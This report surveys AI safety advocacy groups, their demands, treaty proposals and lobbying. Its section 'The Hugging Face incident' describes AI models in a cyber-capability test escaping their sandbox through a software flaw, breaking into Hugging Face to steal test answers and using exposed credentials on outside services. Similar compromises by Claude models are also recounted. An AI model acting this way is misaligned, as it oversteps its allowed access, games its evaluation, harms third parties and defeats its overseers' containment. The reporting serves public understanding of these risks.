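# Goals, demands and theories of change in AI safety advocacy

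## What is AI safety advocacy, and who does it?

AI safety advocacy is organised work to change what governments, companies and the public do about the risks of advanced AI. Advocates seek laws, treaties, company promises and public pressure, while AI safety researchers look for technical ways to keep AI systems reliable and under human control. Most advocacy organisations are small non-profits in the United States and Britain, and most are less than five years old. The majority worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and even more about the superintelligence that could follow, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most fields.

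### Goals, demands and theories of change

A group's goal is the outcome it wants. Its demand, or ask, is what it publicly asks a named actor to do to further that goal. Its theory of change is the chain of steps by which it expects its work to achieve the goal, and the assumptions behind each step.

PauseAI, an international network of protest groups, is a convenient example because it publishes its goals, demands and theory of change. Its *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* gives the goal as "preventing catastrophe" and the public demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. A pause is a temporary halt to developing more capable systems, usually until stated conditions are met. In PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, the conditions are that people know how to develop such systems safely and under democratic control.

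Why a treaty? PauseAI argues that most AI researchers and most of the public already share its worries, and that the obstacle is the race. Any company or country that stops alone hands the lead to a rival. So governments have to stop together, and they won't do that without pressure from home. The British chapter spells out how the pressure might arise in *One year of PauseAI UK*. Roughly:

1. As AI improves, more people become alarmed by it. The chapter counts on this and leaves most of the persuading to others.
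2. Local groups organise the alarmed into a constituency, that is, voters who visibly care about an issue, so that politicians expect to gain or lose by it.
3. A serious accident, but one that humanity survives, pushes AI risk onto every front page. The organisation has to exist before that happens, because it would be too late to build one afterwards.
4. The prime minister, facing huge marches, opens negotiations. Countries can enforce the resulting agreement because a handful of firms control the supply of advanced AI chips.

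Any of these links could break while the others hold. People may be frightened but stay at home, or march and be ignored, or persuade the British government and then find that the US and Chinese governments won't negotiate. Someone can also share PauseAI's goal but reject its demand, or accept both but think that marches are the wrong way to achieve them.

Demands also differ in whether they are concrete or process-based. A concrete demand is for a specific act or rule, so anyone can check whether the target complied. For example, Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, wants the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to announce a summit on a pause treaty. A process-based goal is a demand for a procedure, institution or right that will settle later decisions. On the sign-up page for its *March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug calls on the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in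 which ordinary people would work out what the rules should be, though nobody can know in advance what an assembly would decide. Some proposals make a concrete act depend on a procedure. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which countries would pause once their AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable.

Finally, advocacy strategies differ in method. An insider strategy seeks change through briefings, drafting, expert advice and jobs inside institutions, while an outsider strategy uses public pressure through protests, petitions, campaigns and direct action. Few groups use only one. PauseAI UK organises marches, but it also sent every MP a memo before a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025 and drafted some of the speeches.

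### What the groups fear

Most of this work is driven by the fear that people will lose control of AI by building systems more capable than themselves, which pursue goals nobody chose and which nobody can stop. At worst this means human extinction, as one marcher in London told the news agency Anadolu in an interview that appeared in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. A second fear is misuse, for instance by someone who uses AI to attack computer networks or build weapons. A third is concentration of power, where AI does what its owners want and the owners are a few companies or an authoritarian state. To guard against this, PauseAI UK wants any sufficiently large group of countries to be able to veto the deployment of a superhuman system. Pull the Plug is more concerned with harms that are already happening, such as lost work, damage to children and the environmental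 impact of data centres. This difference affects what groups demand, since a pause on training new models would do little about the products already on sale.

### The groups, by method

Three groups mainly organise street protests. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023. It is now a federation with chapters in countries including Britain, France and Germany. PauseAI US is a separate body with the same name but little shared management. Stop AI broke away in 2024. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI says the split came because its leaders would not let Stop AI's future founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, carry out illegal direct action. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and Reichstadter went on hunger strike in September 2025. That November, OpenAI reportedly locked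 down its offices after threats from a person linked to the group. Stop AI said a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague; it denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up the third group, Pull the Plug, in Britain at the end of 2025.

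ControlAI shares PauseAI's fear of extinction but holds no demonstrations. It grew out of Conjecture, an AI startup run by Connor Leahy. It runs advertisements and approaches politicians directly, and has persuaded British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on extinction risk.

Some of the older organisations came to advocacy from research or convening experts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, spent most of two decades on the theory of how to make a superintelligence safe and now argues for an international halt. PauseAI UK leaves drafting treaty texts to MIRI. The Future of Life Institute organises open letters, lobbies, and funds other groups (including the publisher of Transformer, the news outlet behind the guide above). The Center for AI Safety does research and trains researchers, and has a separate Action Fund that lobbies in the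 United States.

Others concentrate on American politics. Encode, which began as a student organisation, supports bills in Congress and in the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by the former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies in Washington, and the Alliance for Secure AI tries to alert the American public through the media. The Midas Project is a watchdog that publicises gaps between what AI developers promise and what they do. It also runs corporate campaigns, which use public pressure to get one company to make or keep a specific commitment.

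### From expert letters to street protest

For years, AI safety advocacy took place among experts. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together at a conference in Puerto Rico, which produced an open letter on keeping AI beneficial. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017, produced a list of principles.

Two public statements in 2023 reached a much wider audience. In March, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful. In May, the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it. Barten and Meindertsma noted soon afterwards that the UN secretary-general and the British prime minister had echoed the concern.

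Street protest began in the same month as the second statement, when PauseAI demonstrated outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. ControlAI followed in October, in the weeks before the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and flew a blimp over the event. ControlAI takes credit in its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* for keeping the labs' "responsible scaling policies" out of the summit's final text, but this is hard to verify because governments had their own reasons for leaving them out. By May 2024 PauseAI could hold protests in thirteen countries at once, though most were small. PauseAI and Pull the Plug held the first sizeable march in London on 28 February 2026, walking past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates peak attendance at about 300, compared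 with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two events in the summer and early autumn of 2026 brought AI risk into the news for people who had never heard of these groups.

Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July it reported a break-in that it said was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". It did not know whose system it was. Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that OpenAI took responsibility five days later.

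OpenAI (2026) gave this account. Its staff were running an internal test of how well its models could attack computer systems. They had deliberately reduced the safeguards that make models refuse such work, so that the test would measure the most the models could do. The test environment had no direct access to the internet. The models, which included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, used a great deal of computing power looking for a way out and found one through a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software. Once online, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers from its database. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team separately noticed the unusual activity.

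OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". It shut the prototype down, and by 28 July it had found a small number of other cases in which its models had used exposed login details to get into accounts on outside services. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous AI behaviour, for an independent assessment. Others in the industry wanted more details sooner. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described the company's president, Greg Brockman, dodging journalists' questions about the incident.

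The incident is a poor guide to how the same models behave with ordinary customers, because they had weakened safeguards and instructions to pursue advanced attacks, and OpenAI believes they were fixated on a narrow testing goal. It is still relevant to loss of control, because nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face and the containment meant to hold them failed. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, took the incident as proof that safety depends on openness and on giving every defender access to AI, which is close to the opposite of what PauseAI wants.

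Within about a week, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, made its own disclosure. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), a configuration error had given three versions of Anthropic's Claude models internet access during similar tests, and the models had compromised the systems of three organisations. Both companies paused some of their evaluations.

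### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text and other data. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He proposed that the labs coordinate, and said that avoiding a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". PauseAI, which wanted to stop the kind of work Coxon had been doing, had made roughly the same demand since 2023.

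Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported Coxon's argument that safety work at the labs is real but inadequate to the pressure around it, and that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon did not accuse his colleagues of faking their concern. Exame's *Aos 27 anos, ele trabalhou no ChatGPT e no Claude* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face break-in was among the episodes that had weighed on him. He told Fox News that the risk of current models taking over was still minimal, but that he was frightened of systems that improve themselves, perhaps as early as the following year.

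Two things gave the warning unusual weight. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, as Mills (2026) first reported in *Scoop*, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the company's technology. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The figure is a personal estimate, given without a calculation, but the admission about the plan is harder to dismiss because he leads the work.

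According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Exame gives similar numbers but describes them as views, which is probably right and would mean that fewer people saw the posts. Either way, no earlier warning from inside the industry had spread so widely. Within days, the heads of rival labs agreed that development should slow down. President Trump answered that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed, and China dismissed the American executives' worries as "fearmongering".

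Advocates played a part in this, though people disputed how large it was. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reported Coxon's account that he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Those people quickly amplified his posts. They included researchers at non-profits, some of which have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money. Opponents of regulation called the resignation and the publicity a coordinated plot to win rules that would favour the biggest companies. The reporting supports the claim that advocates amplified his posts, but it does not show that anybody arranged the resignation.

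Far fewer people marched. PauseAI UK's next march, on 21 November, drew roughly 1,000 people, about three times the February turnout, according to ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026). On 5 December, Pull the Plug drew hundreds more, with Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK among its supporters. Its spokesman told reporters that they wanted "people-led regulation", according to News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Some protesters carried banners calling for a halt to new data centres.

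## What exactly do the groups demand?

A banner can call for a halt without making clear who should halt what. Anyone who wanted to comply, whether a minister or the head of an AI company, would need answers to six questions:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do?
3. Which AI systems does the demand cover?
4. When does it start?
5. What ends it?
6. How can outsiders check that people are complying?

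Few advocates answer all six. A blank isn't always an oversight, because more people will sign a text that commits them to less.

### The 2023 pause letter, part by part

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on "all AI labs" to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The letter is less precise than it looks. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and MIRI's director, Nate Soares.

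The signatories were clearest about who should act and when. The labs should stop at once, and if they didn't, governments should impose a moratorium. But the signatories didn't name the "key actors" they wanted in the pause or say which governments should step in, and a US moratorium would not have bound a Chinese lab.

The signatories called on the labs to stop training, but the labs could go on selling and researching the models they had. The signatories wrote that they did not want a pause on AI development in general.

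The limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", is harder to apply. Power could mean the amount of computation used in training, the size of the model or its test scores, and a new system might be above GPT-4 on one measure and below it on another. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training computation, so a rival couldn't have worked out where the limit was even if everyone had agreed on the measure.

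The signatories asked for a pause of "at least 6 months" but set no condition for ending it. They wanted labs and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but they didn't make resumption depend on finishing them. A lab could have written no protocols, resumed training in late September and still met the six-month minimum.

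Finally, the pause had to be "public and verifiable", but the signatories did not say who would verify it or how. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing, certification and legal liability. Verifying a pause would require roughly that kind of tracking, but no government could have set it up in time, because the pause was due to start immediately.

### Eight more texts

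The Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety issued two months later, is not really a demand. It declares that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", but it commits nobody to any particular action. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter later accurately described it as "acknowledging AI extinction risks". The statement helped to make the subject respectable, and Sam Altman could sign it without changing anything OpenAI did.

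Other texts call for a halt to some kinds of AI development. PauseAI (2024) wanted a treaty to halt the training of systems above GPT-4's level "until we know how to build them safely" and can be sure of democratic control. Stop AI's proposal, as of September 2025, calls on governments to "destroy any existing general-purpose AI model" and "permanently ban their development". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is at least "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". It had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026.

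MIRI went into the most detail and drafted a whole treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles under which countries would not build superintelligence or let anyone within their borders try to. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is a shorter guide to the draft.

The last three texts leave much of the substance for others to decide. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), organised by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, and The Future Society, an international think tank, urges governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026. Red lines are prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. British parliamentarians who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree that the UK should keep its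 promise to "introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Pull the Plug calls for "legally binding Citizens' Assemblies", according to Transformer.

| Text | Who must act | What they must do | Which systems | Start | End | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | All AI labs, or else governments | Pause training | "More powerful than GPT-4" | Immediately | No condition; at least six months | "Verifiable", no method |
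| Center for AI Safety, 2023 statement | Blank | Treat extinction risk as a priority | AI in general | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| PauseAI, 2024 proposal | All UN member states | Sign a treaty that halts training | Above any of three GPT-4 limits | After a summit, no date | When people can build them safely and control them democratically | International agency, chip tracking, inspections |
| Stop AI, 2025 proposal | Governments, the US first | Ban and destroy | GPT-4 level and above, later almost all neural networks | Immediately for the largest | Never | Hardware tracking, new US agency |
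| MIRI, draft treaty | US and China, then others | Ban superintelligence, cap training, restrict research | Training above 10^24 operations | In stages, no date | No set end; review every three years | Chip monitoring, resident inspectors, spying |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Governments | Agree prohibitions | For negotiators to settle | End of 2026 | None | "Robust enforcement", for negotiators to settle |
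| Future of Life Institute, 2025 statement | Blank | Prohibit development | Superintelligence | Blank | Not before scientific consensus and public buy-in | Blank |
| ControlAI, UK text | The UK | Introduce binding regulation | "The most powerful AI systems" | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Pull the Plug | UK government | Set up binding citizens' assemblies | AI in general | Blank | Blank | Blank |

### Which systems?

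Groups that want to stop the training of very large models have to say how large. They usually propose a compute threshold, a legal rule that applies when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

In 2024 PauseAI counted a model as "more powerful than GPT-4" if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10^25 operations in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. This is a large improvement on the 2023 letter, although the last test requires somebody to predict a model's abilities before the model exists.

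Fixed limits on training compute go out of date in two ways. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and by 2025, according to MIRI, there were about thirty. A limit that would have stopped companies from going further in early 2023 would therefore have required them to go back by 2025. Meanwhile, better training methods get more ability out of each operation, so the same limit allows stronger and stronger systems. PauseAI expected that somebody would eventually be able to train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, and wanted governments to consider limiting the publication of new training methods and the improvement of chips. In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI gives no number and wants to "globally halt frontier AI development". The term "frontier" doesn't need updating as the technology advances, but it lets a company dispute whether its next model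 is covered, which a limit of 10^25 operations does not.

MIRI's draft would set a limit ten times lower. Nobody could use more than 10^24 operations to train a model, or more than 10^23 for post-training, the further training that follows the first and largest stage. Anyone who used more than 10^22 would have to report it. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices, and a well-funded university lab has roughly that much hardware, so the rules would affect academics as well as OpenAI.

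Signatories would also restrict research into more efficient training and faster chips, since such advances would weaken these limits. One precedent MIRI cites is the "born secret" doctrine of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Many scientists would probably object more to these research restrictions than to any of the numerical limits.

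Stop AI starts from a training threshold of 10^25 operations and then proposes 10^12, which seems to be a mistake. It describes 10^12 operations as similar in power to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and ran at 80 teraflops. But a teraflop here is a speed, a trillion operations per second, while a training threshold is a total. Watson would have performed 10^12 operations in about an eightieth of a second. Training almost any neural network in practical use takes more than that, so the limit would also rule out the specialised tools that Stop AI wants to spare. Stop AI does accept severe disruption, and would rather phase systems out quickly than slowly, on the grounds that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

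The groups also differ on models that already exist. Stop AI would destroy them, while Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI applications that are safe. PauseAI's proposed halt applies to training, and a new international agency would approve deployments.

Other texts define the danger by what a system can do. This is closer to what people fear, but the definitions are inconsistent. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the institute's press release describes it as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, uses a broader definition, under which a system could qualify by matching human performance "across a broad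 range of domains or tasks". Lawyers could argue about whether today's best models already meet that definition.

Developers cannot tell in advance whether their next training run will produce a system that meets any of these definitions. MIRI uses numerical limits instead because nobody can measure the ability itself until it exists, but those limits would also stop many harmless projects.

### Who acts, and by when?

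PauseAI has given more than one answer to who must act. In 2024 it proposed a treaty for every UN member state, but also held that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", above all the United States. Its *Theory of Change* describes another route, in which one company stops supplying the industry. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and ASML builds the machines TSMC needs, so a refusal by any of the three would halt the whole industry. By mid-2026, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes were describing the demand as a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause". They worried that a pause in the West alone would strengthen the argument that China would win.

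After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Fournes called on Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, Andy Burnham to convene the summit for it, and other governments to act within their own borders and press Washington to join. Trump can accept or refuse a demand addressed to him, whereas "Pause AI" doesn't specify who should act.

Most of the texts have no start date. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives one, saying the red lines should be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. But in the questions and answers beneath it, the organisers suggest two much smaller steps for the end of the year. The UN General Assembly could take up a resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing countries could launch treaty talks with a joint ministerial statement. Either would be an agreement to start talking. The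 organisers could reasonably call that progress, but it falls short of the call that more than 300 prominent people signed.

The same campaign shows how leaving details open can attract a wider range of supporters. The organisers list possible red lines, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and prohibiting systems that copy themselves without human permission, but they endorse none of them and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their signatories include PauseAI, the Chinese AI developer Z.ai, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security, who would be unlikely to all agree on a compute threshold.

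### Who would check?

Most texts do not say how compliance would be checked, and the few groups that do all rely on chips. Software is easy to copy and hide, but training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), co-written by PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that governments could use to stop dangerous training by cutting off access to computing.

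MIRI has worked out the procedure in the most detail. Anyone planning a training run above the reporting limit would send the code, the data and an estimate of the computing power needed to a new international technical body. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and the body could pause it if the results were alarming. Any signatory could ask for an inspection at short notice, whistleblowers would have protected channels, and both countries would keep spying on each other as a further check. Penalties for cheating would range from sanctions to, as a last resort, "targeted cyber or military action".

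More detailed demands commit their supporters to more. Endorsing MIRI's draft means accepting that air strikes on a data centre might be lawful, which signing a letter for a "verifiable" pause does not. MIRI seems aware of the difference and offers its text as an example of a possible agreement, not something for governments to sign as it stands. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a similar warning and notes that its drafters are not policymakers.

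### Concrete or process-based, modest or ambitious

The concreteness and ambition of a demand are separate scales, though people often talk as if concrete demands were radical and process-based goals moderate. Concreteness is whether anyone can check compliance, and ambition is how much the target would have to give up to comply.

Stop AI's demand that governments destroy every model at GPT-4's level is concrete and ambitious. Fournes's request that Burnham announce a summit is just as easy to check but modest, since Burnham could do it in one speech and no AI company would immediately have to change anything.

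Process-based goals also range from modest to very ambitious. Pull the Plug's call for the government to "fund" citizens' assemblies is modest, because ministers could pay for an assembly and then ignore its decisions. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that after the February march, a coalition of campaign groups wanted the government to "back binding Citizens' Assemblies on AI and implement their decisions". Ministers would then be promising to carry out policies that nobody had written yet, on a subject they regard as vital to the economy. The word "binding" makes the demand much more ambitious but no more concrete. It also raises a legal question that the campaigners haven't answered, because the British Parliament can overrule any body it creates, so an assembly could bind ministers only for as long as Parliament let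 it.

A demand can also become more ambitious in steps. MIRI, which doesn't expect governments to adopt its treaty right away, suggests that the US and China begin with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, while each starts to track its own chips. Next they would open a secure channel between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. Each step is fairly concrete, and the early ones would require little of either country.

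A demand can be vague without being process-based. ControlAI's "binding regulation" is a demand for a law, and it will be clear whether Parliament passes one, but the signatories don't say what the law would contain. Either a duty to file an annual safety report or a ban on superintelligence would meet the demand, so nobody can say how ambitious it is. ControlAI also has a more exact proposal, a full "surgical" AI bill that it drafted with the help of parliamentary lawyers. It has presented the bill to Downing Street and invites legislators to introduce it.

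### Bans that end in a procedure

Many of these demands begin with a concrete rule and end with a procedure. The 2025 superintelligence statement is the clearest example. Its prohibition is concrete, at least once somebody has settled the definition of superintelligence, but lifting it depends on scientists and the public. The Future of Life Institute doesn't say who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, how large a majority would be enough, which public it means, or whether "strong public buy-in" means a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. Because the ban is only "not lifted before" the two conditions hold, it could also stay in place after they do.

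PauseAI's demand takes the same form, with safety and democratic control as the conditions. PauseAI concedes that controlling AI may be impossible, and says that in that case the world should never train such systems. The pause could therefore last anywhere from a few years to forever, depending on what researchers find. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running and has rules and a review process in place.

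When a demand combines a ban with a procedure for lifting it, whoever runs the procedure decides how long the ban lasts, so who runs it matters as much as the ban. Stop AI understood this, and wants the industry policed by a US agency whose members "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve". Such an agency would never recommend lifting the ban, whatever the evidence. Stop AI does leave one real choice to a vote, in which members of a profession could decide to keep an AI tool out of their work.

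MIRI gives the decision to governments. Under its draft, the technical body could adjust most thresholds, and its director-general could change key ones for up to thirty days in an emergency. The United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, and fundamental changes would need both to agree, so neither could loosen the ban for everyone on its own. Either could leave with twelve months' notice, but would have to cooperate while the others made sure it couldn't go on to build a superintelligence. The hardest question about the design is how the others would do this if the United States or China left.

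### When the demand is not the goal

A group could avoid all this by demanding exactly what it wants. Stop AI more or less does, since it wants nobody ever to build AI more capable than people and demands a permanent ban. PauseAI wants to prevent catastrophe, and da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". They argue that a pause is the available measure that most directly gains time, and say they would back a better one if it appeared. They also think that a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one demand that is easy to state and defend.

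Fournes gave two more reasons when a commenter pressed him. The first is protection against co-option, in which actors with other aims take over a movement's support. If a politician offers a voluntary code and calls it victory, members who joined to get a pause can see that the code isn't a pause. The second is that a large movement should push for the safest policy, which he thinks is a pause. He described PauseAI's real product as a large body of voters who understand the risk and would also support red lines, an international agency or the mere capacity to pause.

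Another commenter pointed out that the protection against co-option only works if outsiders know who speaks for the movement, and asked PauseAI to make that obvious. Fournes's two points are also in tension. A precise demand protects a movement because members won't accept substitutes, but if the demand is an instrument, leaders may want to replace it. If they found a better one next year, they would have to persuade thousands of people who had marched for a pause, under the name PauseAI, to accept it.

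The gap between goal and demand causes other problems. A group can win its demand and miss its goal, as would have happened if every lab had stopped for six months in 2023 and then carried on as before. The public may also not hear the goal. Someone who attended the London march in February 2026 complained, in a comment under da Rui and Fournes's article, that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. The organisations on that march had different worries. Besides Pull the Plug, PauseAI (2026) listed a third partner, Assemble, which advocates citizens' assemblies. A shared demand let them march together but gave passers-by little idea of why PauseAI was there.

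A demand can also be deliberately smaller than what the group wants. A commenter from CeSIA, who broadly agreed with da Rui and Fournes, thought there were "much more palatable ways" to put the idea to policymakers than the word "pause". In Britain, ControlAI asks for less than it wants. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told California Insider that "countries should prohibit the development of superintelligence", but the text that British parliamentarians sign contains no prohibition. In a version for another country, ControlAI asks the government to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, so it seems to have chosen the British wording to suit what British politicians will accept.

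The smaller demand has won support from a former minister for AI and members of every large British party, but it also makes the total number of supporters hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 lawmakers backed a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat, which is neither regulation nor a ban. Each of them has endorsed only the claims that superintelligence would compromise security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. Some of them may well oppose the ban that Miotti wants.

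## What does access to government win, and what does it cost?

ControlAI's British text asks for little so that many politicians will sign it, which makes sense only if signatures help change policy. The insider theory of change holds that they do. Ministers, officials and legislators can change the rules on AI, but few of them understand the technology and they have little time to learn. A small group that can explain the risk and provide a workable draft may therefore have influence far out of proportion to its size. The theory assumes that ignorance is the main obstacle, that informed officials will act on what they learn, and that the policies will outlast the people who adopted them.

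In the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026), Andrea Miotti calls the obstacle to preventing superintelligence an "awareness gap". Most lawmakers have never heard that AI might cause extinction, and they won't spend money or use diplomatic leverage on a threat they don't believe in. Once enough lawmakers believe in it, Miotti expects their countries to prohibit superintelligence at home and form a coalition to prevent it abroad, using the inspections and sanctions that states already use against nuclear proliferation.

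### What insiders won after 2023

The early results were impressive. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included transparency rules for developers. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute the same year and hired researchers from leading labs to test new models, and other countries set up similar bodies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires some developers to do red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), which safety advocates inside regulatory bodies had pushed for. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits all three to the insider approach. That is roughly fair, although ChatGPT had also just made AI hard for governments to ignore.

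Much of this proved fragile. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, which he could do alone because Congress had never voted for it. The EU moved to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act. The American counterpart of the British institute still exists under another name, but it receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

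The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has done much better. It outlived the Conservative government that created it and then a change of Labour prime minister. The autumn 2026 Budget included £120 million for it, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. But it has no legal power over AI companies. A committee of MPs concluded in November that its work "depends on voluntary cooperation", according to Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments to give it statutory powers.

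The institute's clearest influence on policy so far came on 30 November 2026, when Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He drew on a letter from the institute warning that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would work on much more capable systems. Burnham promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the principles he wants other countries to accept, including human control, openness about risks and independent checks on developers.

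This is good evidence for the insider theory. People who cared about AI risk helped to build an institution in 2023, and three years later its staff could warn a prime minister who had taken office with other priorities. The evidence is complicated by a cyberattack the week before, which had knocked some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI. Tom Ough, a commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham's attention.

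### The Direct Institutional Plan

Few advocacy groups can found a government institute, but ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan is meant to work for people who start with no connections. ControlAI first writes specific policies to prevent superintelligence. Its staff then try to inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, from legislators to journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position. In Britain they have concentrated on members of Parliament and of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

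The most detailed account is an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, members of the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. They describe a five-step funnel.

The first is cold outreach, or writing to politicians whom nobody at ControlAI knows. It began in December 2024, and about three of ControlAI's nine to fifteen staff worked on British parliamentarians. Members of the public helped a little. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which the post credits with five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

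Staff then brief politicians, usually one at a time, and talk openly about extinction. By 5 May 2026, staff had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office.

At the third step, they ask the politician to sign the campaign statement. After sixteen months, 125 had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. This is a high rate for a subject most of them had never considered, but politicians who accept a meeting with strangers about AI and extinction are probably more open to the idea than their colleagues. Even if that rate applied to all 160 or so meetings, it would produce only about 78 signatures, so several dozen politicians probably signed by email or before their meeting started.

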